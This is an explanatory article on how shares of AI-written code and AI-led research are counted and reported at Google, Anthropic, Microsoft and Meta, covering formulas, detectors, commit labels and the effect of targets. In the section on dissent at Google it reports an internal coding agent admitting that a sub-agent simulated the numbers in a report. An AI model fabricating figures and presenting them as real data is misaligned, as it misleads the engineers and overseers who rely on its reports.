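# How much of the code and research inside AI companies is done by AI

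## What AI companies report and the terms needed to read it

AI companies use their own AI systems to write software and, increasingly, to do research, and several publish figures on how much of this work AI does. In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in *Cloud Next '26* that 75% of the company's new code was generated by AI and approved by engineers. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that, as of May 2026, its AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

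Some of these percentages are shares of new code, others of merged code, and others of research and development work. Understanding them requires knowing roughly how software is made and what the staff of an AI company do.

### From writing code to merging it

A company keeps the code for its products in a shared codebase. Suppose an export button stops working. An engineer makes a private copy of the files, finds the fault, edits the code and runs the program to check that the button works. The engineer then runs tests, small programs that give the software known inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones, to check that the repair has not broken something else. Once the tests pass, the engineer submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes showing every line added or removed. A second engineer reviews it and either asks for corrections or approves it. After approval, the first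 engineer merges the change, which means adding it to the shared codebase, and users receive it in a later release.

A lot of code is never merged. Researchers write short scripts to plot a result or try out an idea and throw them away the same week, and engineers abandon pull requests halfway. A count of all the code people and machines write at a company can therefore differ a good deal from a count of merged code.

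Code that somebody has accepted and merged can still be useless or faulty. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change before it is merged. When the company ran this review on past changes, it found that Claude would have caught roughly a third of the bugs that its engineers had missed and that later caused incidents on its website, claude.ai.

### Autocomplete, chat and agents

Engineers first used AI in this process at the writing stage. The early tools were a form of autocomplete, in which a model predicts the next few words or lines as the engineer types. The engineer presses a key to accept the suggestion or keeps typing. The engineer still chooses the file, starts the line and reads each suggestion within seconds.

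Chatbots let engineers make larger requests. An engineer could describe a function in ordinary language and copy the resulting code into a text editor. Anthropic dates this stage at the company to 2023–2025 and describes the results as short snippets. These chatbots worked only from what the engineer pasted into the conversation and could not run the code they wrote, so the engineer still had to find the errors.

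A coding agent is an AI system that completes tasks by editing files and running code. It searches the codebase, makes an edit, runs the tests, and uses the error messages to make further edits until the tests pass or it gives up. The engineer's job becomes setting the task and judging the result. Anthropic released its agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025. Before then, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code. Agents can now hand hours of work to other agents. Pichai wrote in April 2026 that Google was moving to "truly agentic workflows", in which engineers direct groups of agents. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*.

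The meaning of "AI-written" has changed as coding tools have moved from autocomplete to agents, and a percentage alone does not show which way of working it covers. With autocomplete, the term describes a line that an engineer began and a model finished. With agents, it can describe a whole pull request in which no person typed anything. One Anthropic employee, whom the company quotes anonymously, had gone about five months without personally writing any code.

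### Engineering and research

Anthropic divides the work of building a large AI model into two broad kinds, engineering and research. Engineering covers writing the code, setting up the infrastructure (the computers and the software that runs them) and overseeing training, the long computation in which a model learns from data. Research covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out which ideas to try next.

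*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction, starting with two job titles. The report came out of a July 2025 workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor them for crashes, fix bugs, find efficiency gains and collect datasets. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve the company's limited computing power. In practice the two jobs overlap. The report also divides the work into four levels, roughly from easiest-looking to hardest-looking to automate: software and hardware engineering, conducting experiments, ideation, and strategy and leadership. Benchmarks, meaning standard tests of what AI systems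 can do, existed for the first two levels, but Toner and colleagues knew of none for the last two.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI, divides the research workflow of a leading AI company more finely, into more than sixty tasks in six categories. It rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. Anthropic used this scale for its 26% figure.

Two cases that Anthropic describes suggest how work is divided between people and AI. In the first, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else. Claude tried one setting after another, isolated the debugging flag that caused the crashes, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days. In the second, in April 2026, the company asked a group of Claude agents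 to work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Progress was measured by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of this gap in a week. The agents closed 97% of it over 800 cumulative hours of work, and they designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

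In both cases a person set the goal. The AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) already considered engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and they expected near-term automation to concentrate on coding, up to and including autonomous agents. Two years later Anthropic still reports large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue. A figure for AI-written code thus covers one part of engineering and leaves out most of a research scientist's work.

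### Six quantities

Public discussion often runs together six quantities that need separate names:

- The share of AI-written code is the amount of AI-written code divided by all the code counted, in a stated unit (lines, for instance) and over a stated period.
- Code volume is the amount of code, or the number of pull requests, that each engineer merges in a given time.
- Self-reported uplift is people's own estimate of how many times more they get done with AI than they would without it.
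- Measured uplift is the same ratio when it comes from observed work, ideally from a randomized trial, an experiment that decides by chance which tasks or people may use AI.
- The share of research led by AI is the portion of a company's research and development work in which AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.
- The acceleration of AI progress is the factor by which AI capabilities improve faster because developers use AI to build them.

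These are easy to confuse. Almost immediately after giving the 75% share, Pichai describes a code migration that agents and engineers together completed six times faster than engineers alone could have a year earlier. The second figure compares speed on a single job, which he describes as particularly complex, and has no fixed relation to the 75%.

The share of code written by AI also doesn't show how much the total volume of code has grown. Suppose engineers wrote 1,000 lines a week before using AI. If they still write 1,000 and AI adds 4,000, AI writes 80% of the code and the total has grown fivefold. If the total stays at 1,000 lines and AI writes 800 of them, AI's share is also 80%, but the total hasn't grown.

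Uplift can also refer to either speed or value, a distinction that METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, made in a survey on the use of AI tools. Speed is the difference AI makes to how long tasks take. Value is what the respondent, the team or its leadership would find worth having. The two differ when people use AI for extra tasks that it does quickly but that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. That may well be right as an estimate of speed, but Anthropic lists the fixes under work that would not have happened without AI, so the company did not save four years of staff time.

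Measured uplift can also be inaccurate. In a February update on its trials with software developers, METR (2026) said its latest estimate was probably too low because the trial was missing tasks on which developers expected AI to help most.

Measures of AI's effect can differ widely even within one company and one year. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March, the median respondent in a poll of 130 of its research staff estimated a fourfold uplift. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that the average in informal polls was around twelvefold by October. It also reports METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times their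 earlier rate, with most of that acceleration attributed by METR to AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because a gain for each person is not the same as a gain for the company.

The share of AI-written code can be high while the acceleration of progress stays near 1, as an invented example shows. A company needs 100 days for each round of improvement to its model. Writing code takes ten of those days, and the other 90 go into waiting for experiments, interpreting them and choosing the next ones. AI then starts writing 90% of the code, which cuts the writing time from ten days to two. The round now takes 92 days, and if each round brings the same improvement as before, progress is 100/92, or about 1.09, times as fast. Code volume may have doubled, because AI writes longer code. The engineers may report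 that they write code five times as fast, and a randomized trial that timed only the writing would find the same speedup. AI leads none of the research. Even if writing code took no time, the round would last 90 days and progress would be only about 1.11 times as fast.

Computer scientists know this limit as Amdahl's law. When a part that takes up a fraction *p* of the total time becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes

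1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. In the example *p* is 0.1 and *s* is 5. If writing code had filled 50 of the 100 days instead of ten, the same fivefold gain would have shortened the round to 60 days and made progress about 1.67 times as fast, with AI still writing 90% of the code. So the share alone cannot tell an outsider which of these two companies he is looking at. He would have to know how much of the time went into writing code in the first place, and also whether the remaining steps stay as quick as they were. Anthropic reports that human code review became a new bottleneck once more code began to move through the company.

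### Why forecasters watch the figures

Forecasters follow these numbers, despite their defects, because they are among the few direct signs of how far AI companies have automated their own research, and of how near they may be to an AI system that develops its own successor without human help, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Benchmarks show what a model can do under test conditions, while data from inside a company reflect actual use. Toner and colleagues note, however, that these data lag behind capability and reach the public almost entirely through "patchy, voluntary" releases. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, similarly wrote in a post included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that outsiders have difficulty judging the pace because most of the research happens within the leading companies. Even outsiders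 with unusual access can share only part of what they see. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The assessment nevertheless led many people to expect advanced AI sooner, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Whether it should have done so depends partly on what they already believed. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, people who expected fast progress thought that automating a growing share of tasks would speed up the automation of the rest. People who expected a plateau thought that AI was working through the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, and that progress would stall when those ran out.

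## How a share of AI-written code is counted

The share of AI-written code is the amount of code attributed to AI divided by the total amount of code counted. Whoever computes it must choose a unit (characters, lines, commits or pull requests), which code to include in the total, at what point code counts, and how to attribute each piece of code to an AI or a person. Different choices can change the result by tens of percentage points even if nobody at the company works any differently.

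Suppose a team merges 10,000 lines of code in a month. AI wrote 7,000 of them, but only 6,000 are labeled as AI-written. People typed 2,000. Conventional code generators, which turn a short specification into code by fixed rules and long predate today's AI, produced the other 1,000. That month the team also runs 30,000 lines of throwaway scripts that it never merges, and AI wrote 29,000 of those.

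| What the team divides | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled AI lines by all merged lines | 6,000 / 10,000 | 60% |
| All AI lines by all merged lines | 7,000 / 10,000 | 70% |
| All AI lines by merged lines, leaving out generated files | 7,000 / 9,000 | 78% |
| All AI lines by merged lines plus scripts | 36,000 / 40,000 | 90% |

The 60% figure is wrong because it misses 1,000 lines that AI wrote. The other three percentages are correct but measure different things. Generated files would be left out of a measure of how much hand-written coding AI has taken over, because no engineer would have typed them anyway, but included in a measure of where the product's code comes from. The 90% mostly reflects scripts, whose lines outnumber merged lines three to one. Anthropic cites scripts and experimental code to explain why its leaders' estimates of 90% or more are higher than its published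 figure for merged code.

### Units, exclusions and timing

Counting characters works well for autocomplete, which often finishes a line that a person began. A count in lines has to credit the whole line to either the person or the AI. Larger units, such as commits and pull requests, are even less precise. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a pull request bundles one or more commits. Anthropic's dashboard for business customers of its agent Claude Code shows the percentage of merged pull requests that contain at least one line written with the agent. If a team merges ten pull requests of 1,000 lines each, and the agent wrote one line in each, this figure is 100%, although the agent wrote only 0.1% of the lines.

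As with generated files, the AI share depends on whether tests are counted. If 3,000 of the hypothetical team's 7,000 AI-written lines are tests and people wrote no tests, excluding tests lowers the AI share from 70% to 57% (4,000 of the remaining 7,000 lines).

AI's share depends on when a company counts lines, because engineers later delete some of them. A company can count a line when an engineer accepts it in the editor, when the team merges it, or some months later if it is still there. Anthropic's dashboard shows one figure for accepted lines, which doesn't subtract later deletions, and another for merged lines. Suppose that within half a year the invented team deletes 1,400 of its merged AI lines and 200 of the lines that people typed. AI wrote 5,600 of the remaining 8,400 lines, so its share falls from 70% to 67%. The share would have risen if the team had deleted mostly human code.

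The share also depends on whose code is counted. In January 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson said AI wrote 70% to 90% of the code company-wide and about 90% of the code for Claude Code, Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*.

### Google's formula for code completion

The clearest formula on record comes from Google and dates from the autocomplete period. In June 2024 Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, defined the fraction of code created with AI assistance through code completion as

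accepted AI characters / (typed characters + accepted AI characters)

The share is measured in characters, using editor logs to identify which ones came from AI. A suggestion counts as AI-written when the engineer accepts it in the editor. An engineer who types 60 characters and accepts a suggestion of 40 has a share of 40%. If the engineer deletes the suggestion a minute later, the share stays at 40%, because the formula doesn't subtract deletions. Pasting in 500 characters from another file doesn't change the share either, because the formula leaves out pasted text.

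By this measure, AI completed 50% of code characters at Google in 2024. In 2022 the share was 2.6% of all added code, according to Google Research's *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity*. Engineers in 2024 accepted 37% of the suggestions they saw. This acceptance rate is easy to confuse with the share of code, but it compares accepted suggestions with suggestions shown, so it could be high even in a month when AI offered very few.

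Leaving out pasted text can more than double the measured share. *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) gives results both ways for the same four weeks of March 2025. The share was 70.6% without pastes and 28.7% with pasted characters added to the denominator, except for whole-file pastes and pastes of 1,000 characters or more.

The two percentages imply how much the engineers typed and pasted. Of every 100 characters counted under the definition that includes pastes, AI supplied 28.7. Those 28.7 are 70.6% of the typed and accepted characters combined, so that combined total is 28.7 / 0.706, or about 40.7. People therefore typed about 12 characters, less than half as many as AI supplied, and pasted about 59, which was most of the text entering the editor.

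Improvements to the software around the model also raise the share. Google's engineers built a cache that reused earlier predictions as a person typed, so that suggestions came faster and changed less from one keystroke to the next. Tabachnyk and colleagues say the cache increased the share of code written by AI by 41% in relative terms. They treat the share as a proxy for productivity and measure productivity itself in other ways.

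Google's later headline figures may not use either version of this formula. The company reported 25% in October 2024, only four months after the 50%, and a change in counting is a likelier explanation than a halving of AI use. The new figure was also described differently, as code that engineers had "reviewed and accepted", a phrase The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse #113* singled out as more interesting than the number. Reviewed code is on its way to being merged, whereas the June formula counted keystrokes. Sundar Pichai's figure for 2025, around 30% according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*, is close to the 28.7% that includes pastes. Google might have adopted the wider denominator, but two similar numbers are weak evidence of that. By April 2026, Google's headline figure had reached 75% (The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new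 code is now written by* traces the series). Much of the work was by then moving to agents, which a formula based on accepted suggestions does not fit.

### Counting what agents write

Agents often edit code without asking anyone to accept a suggestion. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where much of the world's software is stored, sells an AI coding assistant called Copilot. Its customer guide *Lines of Code metrics* includes a sample report in which agent edits add 2,342 lines and delete 947, with an acceptance count of zero. A company that counted only accepted suggestions would miss all 2,342 added lines, so GitHub records agent edits in a separate category. GitHub's logs still have gaps because older versions of editors send no line counts. If a company divides logged AI lines by all its merged lines, engineers using those older versions lower the measured share.

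AI-written code can also be counted without tracking acceptances, by comparing merged code with a record of what the agent produced. Anthropic has published a rule of this kind for its customer dashboard. When a team merges a pull request, the software extracts the added lines and looks for Claude Code sessions that edited the same files between 21 days before the merge and two days after it. It standardizes spacing, quotation marks and capitalization, then matches the added lines against the agent's output. The count excludes empty lines, lines of three characters or fewer, lock files (automatically written lists of the exact software versions a project uses), other generated files, and stored sample data for tests. Code that a developer has rewritten by more than 20% no longer counts as Claude's.

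Anthropic calls the result deliberately conservative, and most of these rules lower the AI count. Dropping generated files raises the share, though, because it shrinks the denominator. Anthropic keeps such files in the denominator when it calculates its own published share of merged code. The invented team's share is 78% without generated files and 70% with them, so a customer whose dashboard shows 78% might have no larger a share of AI-written code than a company that reports 70%.

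### Labels on commits

Outsiders can look for AI labels on public code, even though they can't see a company's editor logs. Some commits list an AI tool as the author, and some end with a line that names an AI as co-author. According to *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026), 17,279 of 589,798 commits (2.93%) carried such a label in the year to 29 July 2026. The commits came from 5,682 GitHub repositories (project folders) behind widely used open-source software. The monthly rate rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026.

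These rates depend on which projects are counted. Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk counted two kinds of marker in fifteen large projects, deliberately favouring the programming language C. Repeating his count for the first half of 2026 gave 0.54%. The same two kinds gave 3.57% across the wider set of repositories, and adding two more kinds raised that only to 4.13%. One company can also dominate a sample. Among packages for NuGet, a registry of code for Microsoft's .NET platform, 6.84% of commits carried a marker, but almost all of these came from a handful of mostly Microsoft-run accounts. Without those accounts, the rate was 0.88%.

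Labels can also be misleading about change over time. Commits naming Claude Code as co-author rose from 97 in December 2025 to 2,037 in March 2026, and this one tool accounts for the jump in the total. Part of the rise may reflect how the tool's users label their work and not only how much they use AI.

Labels miss undeclared AI use. Of the 353 repositories in the sample that contained written instructions for coding agents, 125 had no labelled commit all year. The instructions don't prove that an agent wrote anything, but it's unlikely that so many projects prepared for agents and never used them. A label count is therefore best read as a minimum for the share of commits that involve AI. It is a poor measure of the share of lines written by AI, because a labelled 10,000-line commit counts once no matter how many of those lines the AI wrote.

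### Statistical detectors

A detector is designed to recognise AI-written code from the code itself. Daniotti and three co-authors (*Science*, 2026) used one to estimate that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions that US developers contributed to open-source projects on GitHub at the end of 2024. Python is a programming language, and a function is a self-contained block of code that does one job. The study covered 100,097 US developers and samples from five other countries. The estimates were 23% to 24% for Germany and France, 20% for India, and lower still for Russia and China.

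The researchers trained the detector on functions they knew were written by people or by AI. The human functions came mostly from 2018, before capable AI models existed, with some later examples from standard test sets. To produce the AI functions, the researchers had one language model describe each human function in plain English and a second model write a new function from the description. Both functions in each pair did the same job, so the detector could not succeed merely by learning that people and AI write code for different tasks. Using two models kept the AI version from following the original too closely. GraphCodeBERT, an existing model of programming code, turned each function into a list of numbers that reflected its wording, comments and data flow. A classifier then learned to distinguish the human functions from the AI ones.

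On functions held back from training, the detector scored 0.96 on a measure called ROC AUC. If one picks an AI-written and a human-written function at random, it ranks the AI-written one as more likely to be AI about 96% of the time. That is a good score, but it still leaves mistakes, and over five million functions even a small rate of false alarms would add up. The preprint of the study, by Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, sets out a correction:

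*y* = (*d* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

Here *d* is the share of all functions that the detector flags, *t* is the share of AI-written functions that it flags, *f* is the share of human-written functions that it flags by mistake, and *y* is the estimated share of functions written by AI. In a made-up example where *t* is 90%, *f* is 10%, and the detector flags 33% of functions, *y* is (0.33 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or about 29%.

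The correction works only if *t* and *f* are the same for real-world code as for the training data. The AI examples came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, all OpenAI models released by mid-2024. Daniotti and co-authors report that accuracy was somewhat lower on code from newer models and from real conversations with AI, and that retraining on newer models' output helped. If the true catch rate in the invented case were 80%, a flag rate of 33% would imply a true share of 33%. If instead people in 2024 wrote more like AI than people in 2018 did, the false-alarm rate might be 15%, and the true share would be 24%.

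The detector judges whole functions, long or short, and Daniotti and colleagues kept only those in which a commit had changed more than 80% of the lines. This excludes small repairs to existing code, which make up much of ordinary maintenance. The study also excludes everything outside public Python projects. Daniotti and colleagues draw confidence from the similarity between their 29% and the shares claimed at Microsoft and Amazon. That similarity is weaker support than it seems, because a share of functions and a company's share of its code can agree by accident when the units and denominators differ.

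Still, a detector doesn't rely on developers to label their code honestly and diligently, and researchers can run it on code from years ago. The 29% is about ten times the rate of labelled commits in the more recent *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages*. Undeclared use probably explains a good part of that gap, but it may not explain all of it, because the two samples differ in language, unit and developers.

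### Hard cases

These methods assume that each piece of code has one author. If an AI drafts 100 lines of equal length and an engineer replaces 50 of them, the methods give different results. Google's 2024 formula counts 100 accepted lines for the AI and 50 typed lines for the engineer, which gives 67%. Comparing the draft with the merged code gives 50%, or 0% if a function counts as AI-written only when at most 20% of it has been rewritten. A label on the commit gives 100%. A detector trained only on purely human and purely AI functions has to classify a mixed function as one or the other. The 50% figure describes the final text best, but it doesn't account for difficulty, and the engineer may have kept the easy half and had to rethink the hard one.

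Suppose an engineer spends two days working out how a payment system should recover from a failed transfer, writes a page of instructions, and has an agent produce 400 lines in ten minutes. The methods would largely agree on an AI share near 100%, because the AI wrote practically all of the code. That figure is accurate for who produced the text but greatly understates the engineer's share of the work. The opposite error occurs when a chatbot finds the solution and the engineer types it in by hand, because editor logs record the code as human work. If the engineer pastes the chatbot's code instead, Google's 2024 formula excludes it. The version that includes pastes counts it in the denominator but not the numerator, which lowers the AI share.

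A mechanical rename takes hardly any thought, but it can change the AI share of merged lines considerably. Suppose the invented team renames one function, which changes a single line in each of 3,000 files. If an agent makes the edits, the AI share rises from 70% to 77% (10,000 out of 13,000). If an engineer uses the rename command that editors have had for decades, the share falls to 54% (7,000 out of 13,000), although the resulting code is identical. If an agent writes a ten-line script that does the renaming, somebody has to decide whether to count ten AI-written lines or 3,000. Counting commits instead of lines removes most of this distortion, because the whole rename can go into one commit, but it can also give the rename the same weight as a month's work on a new feature.

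## The shares reported by Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google has given four main figures for AI-written code since October 2024. Pichai (2024) announced the first in prepared remarks on an earnings call, where a listed company presents its quarterly results to investors. The next two come from answers to analysts' questions in the *2025 Q1 Earnings Call* (2025) and *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The fourth is in Pichai's blog post for the Cloud Next conference.

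| Date | Speaker and occasion | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Sundar Pichai, prepared remarks on an earnings call | "more than a quarter of all new code", generated by AI, "then reviewed and accepted by engineers" |
| April 2025 | Pichai, answering an analyst | 25% of checked-in code "involves people accepting AI-suggested solutions", and the number is now "well over 30%" |
| October 2025 | Anat Ashkenazi, chief financial officer, answering an analyst | "nearly half of all code generated by AI" |
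| April 2026 | Pichai, blog post | "75% of all new code", "AI-generated and approved by engineers", "up from 50% last fall" |

None of these statements gives a unit, a period or a rule for attributing code to AI. The April 2025 remark comes closest to a definition, since it refers to checked-in (merged) code that "involves" an accepted suggestion. That category is much wider than code that AI wrote. Like the pull-request figure on Anthropic's dashboard, it may include a whole change because of one accepted line.

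Pichai was recalling a number in conversation ("I think, the last time I said a number, it was, like, 25%"), so he probably didn't mean to redefine the measure. But his wording was loose enough that trade publications reported different quantities. CRN's *Google Q1 2025 Earnings* (2025) reported the 30% as the share of employees who accept AI-suggested code. Digital Watch's *Google boosts AI in coding and cloud growth* (2025) called it a share of all code at Google and, a paragraph later, a share of code changes.

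Ashkenazi mentioned the autumn 2025 figure in passing, when an analyst asked where Alphabet could still save money. She said "all code" but must have meant new code, since the literal reading would include everything Google's engineers have written since the 1990s. Pichai's "50% last fall" is presumably the same figure rounded up, and according to Capacity (2026), the 75% figure was given as "nearly 75%" on stage at Cloud Next. Differences of a few percentage points between Google's figures therefore mean little.

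The 2026 wording doesn't specify what "AI-generated" covers. An engineer's approval shows that code passed review, but not how much of it the engineer rewrote first. A Japanese summary of a Google research paper, HeadTopics' *Google、自社LLMでAIコード作成比率75%超えの開発効率革命*, describes the share as more than 75% of code "written or drafted" by AI. If Google does count drafts, lines that a person later replaced still count as AI-generated. According to the summary, Google also tracks how many AI-generated lines remain unchanged in the codebase after 14 days. Google could apparently publish a share of surviving code, which would be more informative, but its headline figures haven't reported one.

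The share Google reported tripled in eighteen months. AI's share almost certainly did rise steeply, because in that time Google's engineers went from accepting suggestions to handing tasks to agents. But Google's descriptions of the figure differ from one occasion to the next, and it has never said that it held the method constant, so a growth rate fitted to the four figures could partly reflect changes in counting. The figures support the claim that AI went from a minor to a major source of new code at Google, but they are too weak a basis for extrapolation.

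### Google's statements after April 2026

Google then stopped updating the number. A week after the blog post, in the *Q1 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) spoke of agents and "a faster velocity" but gave no share, and he gave none in his prepared remarks in July. On a podcast in October 2026, he said "that number in our world today is like meaningless" because AI deeply influences every part of the code that Google touches (Hindustan Times, *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*).

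He has a point about influence, because once every engineer uses AI for something, the share of code that AI has influenced is 100% and stays there. But the share that AI has written could still change, and an outsider would learn something from knowing whether it was 80% or 98%.

Pichai instead said that in the four weeks after Google launched its model Gemini 4 Argon, engineers submitted 30% more changelists (Google's word for code changes), and rollbacks, in which engineers undo a change that caused trouble, fell by a third. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* notes that this does not establish how much of the improvement is due to AI. It is also unclear whether the number of rollbacks or the rate per changelist fell by a third. If the number did, the rate fell by almost half (0.67 / 1.30 is about 0.51). If the rate did, the number fell by only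 13%. Four weeks is also a short time for faults to surface, particularly in changes from the fourth week.

On the earnings call later that month, Pichai said that teams in Chrome, Ads and Search had used Argon to ship 35% more code with 30% fewer errors, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*. These figures measure volume and quality, so they can't be converted into an AI share or added to the earlier series.

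### Microsoft

Microsoft's best-known figure comes from an on-stage conversation at Meta's LlamaCon conference in April 2025. Mark Zuckerberg asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, how much of the company's code AI was writing. Nadella answered "maybe 20%, 30%" of the code in Microsoft's repositories, which headlines mostly reported as 30%. He added that some projects were probably written entirely by software, and that results varied by programming language, with good progress in Python and less in C++.

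The hedges matter because Microsoft has a great deal of old code in C and C++, including much of Windows. A company-wide average could combine a very high share in new Python projects with a very low one in the operating system. Nadella's phrase about code in the repositories "today" also describes all existing code, whereas Google usually refers to new code. Suppose a company has 100 million lines of code and adds ten million a year. For AI-written code to reach 30% of the total, AI would have to write every new line for more than four years (43 of 143 million lines). To reach 30% of one year's additions, it would have to write only three million lines. Nadella didn't specify new code, but he very likely meant it, since coding assistants had been in wide use for only a few years.

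In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Judson Althoff, then Microsoft's chief commercial officer, had told staff that AI generated 35% of the code for new products. New products contain little of the old code on which AI did worst, so one would expect their share to be higher than April's 30% even if nothing had changed since. The 35% figure is therefore not evidence of a rise over those three months.

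### Meta

Most of the public information about Meta consists of forecasts. In January 2025 Zuckerberg said on Joe Rogan's podcast that Meta would probably have an AI that year that could work as a mid-level engineer. At LlamaCon in April he did not have a current figure to hand but guessed that AI would do perhaps half of the development within a year. That same month he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI would write most of the code for Meta's work on its Llama models within 12 to 18 months, and that he did not mean autocomplete. That forecast covered a single research effort, while the one at LlamaCon covered development generally.

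According to press reports, Meta set an internal target for 2026 that 65% of engineers should use AI for more than 75% of the code they commit. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) described this sort of goal more loosely, saying Meta was targeting "similar levels" to Google's 75% by the middle of the year. The two measures differ because Google's figure is a share of code, while Meta's target is a share of engineers who pass a threshold.

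Meta could meet its target with very different shares of its code written using AI. Suppose all engineers commit the same amount of code, and the 35% who miss the threshold use no AI. The other 65% would then need to use AI for about 75% of their code, which makes the company-wide share about 49% (0.65 × 0.75). If those 65% commit only half of the company's code, a share of about 38% would be enough. Meta could also meet the target with a share close to 100%. Code counted as written using AI may also include code that the engineer largely wrote.

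Meta does not appear to have published a measured company-wide share of AI-written code. The closest figures come from its chief financial officer, Susan Li, who said on an earnings call in January 2026 that output per engineer had risen 30% since the start of 2025, mostly because of coding agents, and that the output of the heaviest users had risen 80% in a year. These increases in output would be compatible with almost any share of AI-written code. The 80% figure is also hard to interpret because engineers who were already becoming more productive may have taken up the tools most eagerly.

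### Targets and performance reviews

When a company sets a target for the share of code written by AI, the share becomes a less reliable measure of how much work AI does. An engineer might merge 100 lines a week, 40 of them written by AI, and have a manager who wants the share to reach 75%. The engineer can get there by having an agent do more of the real work, as the company hopes. The engineer can also work out a solution as before and dictate 35 of the remaining 60 lines to an agent instead of typing them, which saves almost no time. Or the engineer can leave the working code alone and have the agent add 140 lines of unnecessary tests and comments, so that AI has written 180 of 240 lines. The team then has more code to review and maintain, and the software is no different for users.

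Economists call this problem Goodhart's law. When a measure becomes a target, it tends to stop being a good measure. A threshold like Meta's also distorts the figure in another way, because it gives an engineer at 70% a reason to have the agent write a few more lines but gives no such reason to an engineer already at 95%.

Business Insider reported in June 2025 that Julia Liuson, who ran Microsoft's developer division, had told managers to consider employees' use of AI in performance reviews and had written that using it was no longer optional. In November 2025 the same outlet reported that Meta would make "AI-driven impact" a core expectation in its reviews from 2026. Engineers can meet a requirement to use AI by padding their usage, but to judge impact, a manager has to ask what the code achieved. Because impact is hard to judge and usage is easy to count, managers may well end up relying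 on usage figures in practice.

The companies still have a reasonable case for adoption goals. Working with an agent is a skill, and an engineer who tries one on a hard task, gets a poor result and goes back to writing code by hand may never learn which tasks it does well, or may not notice when a better model arrives. A goal makes people persist through the unproductive first weeks. The company also learns where its tools fail, which is more useful if it sells them. Pichai writes that Google wants to be "customer zero" for its own technology, meaning its first and most demanding user. His example is a Gemini app for Mac that a team took from idea to prototype in a few days using Google's own agent platform.

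This argument justifies getting engineers to use agents, but it is no reason to trust the resulting percentage. A company could encourage learning without trying to raise the percentage, for instance by asking every engineer to try an agent on one real task a week. Google also has a commercial reason to prefer a high number, because it wants to be customer zero. Pichai published the 75% at a conference for cloud customers, to whom Google was selling coding agents.

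### Dissent among Google's staff

Some Google employees dispute that the tools work as well as the company suggests. 404 Media (2026) saw dozens of memes critical of AI from Memegen, an internal message board, including several from the week in May when Google presented new AI products at its annual conference. In one, an employee had asked Jetski, Google's internal coding tool, where the numbers in a report came from, and the tool replied that a sub-agent had simulated them rather than taken them from live systems. More than 400 colleagues upvoted the post. Another meme showed the author of a huge AI-written code change dancing while its reviewers stared into the distance.

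Memes are poor evidence of what a workforce thinks. Unhappy people post more than contented ones, and a few hundred upvotes are not many in a company with well over 100,000 employees. One source estimated that staff had shared between the high hundreds and thousands of such memes in a year, but 404 Media could not confirm the number.

The employees' own accounts are more useful, although they too are anonymous. One said that AI had relieved the pressure of writing code but that "everything else has become the bottleneck", and named slow tests and builds, delays in human review, and infrastructure that Google had designed to be stable rather than fast. Anthropic also found that human review became a bottleneck when there was more code to review. The same employee said he could easily have AI generate 100 separate tasks, but finishing the job still needed a person and took as long as ever.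 A second employee described losing a testing project because the company preferred AI work, and being moved to a project on agents.

None of this contradicts the 75%, since AI can write three quarters of the new code at a company where reviewers are overwhelmed. The complaints are what one would expect if code had become easy to write but not easy to check. But they are a reason not to treat the share as a sign of how much faster the work gets done.

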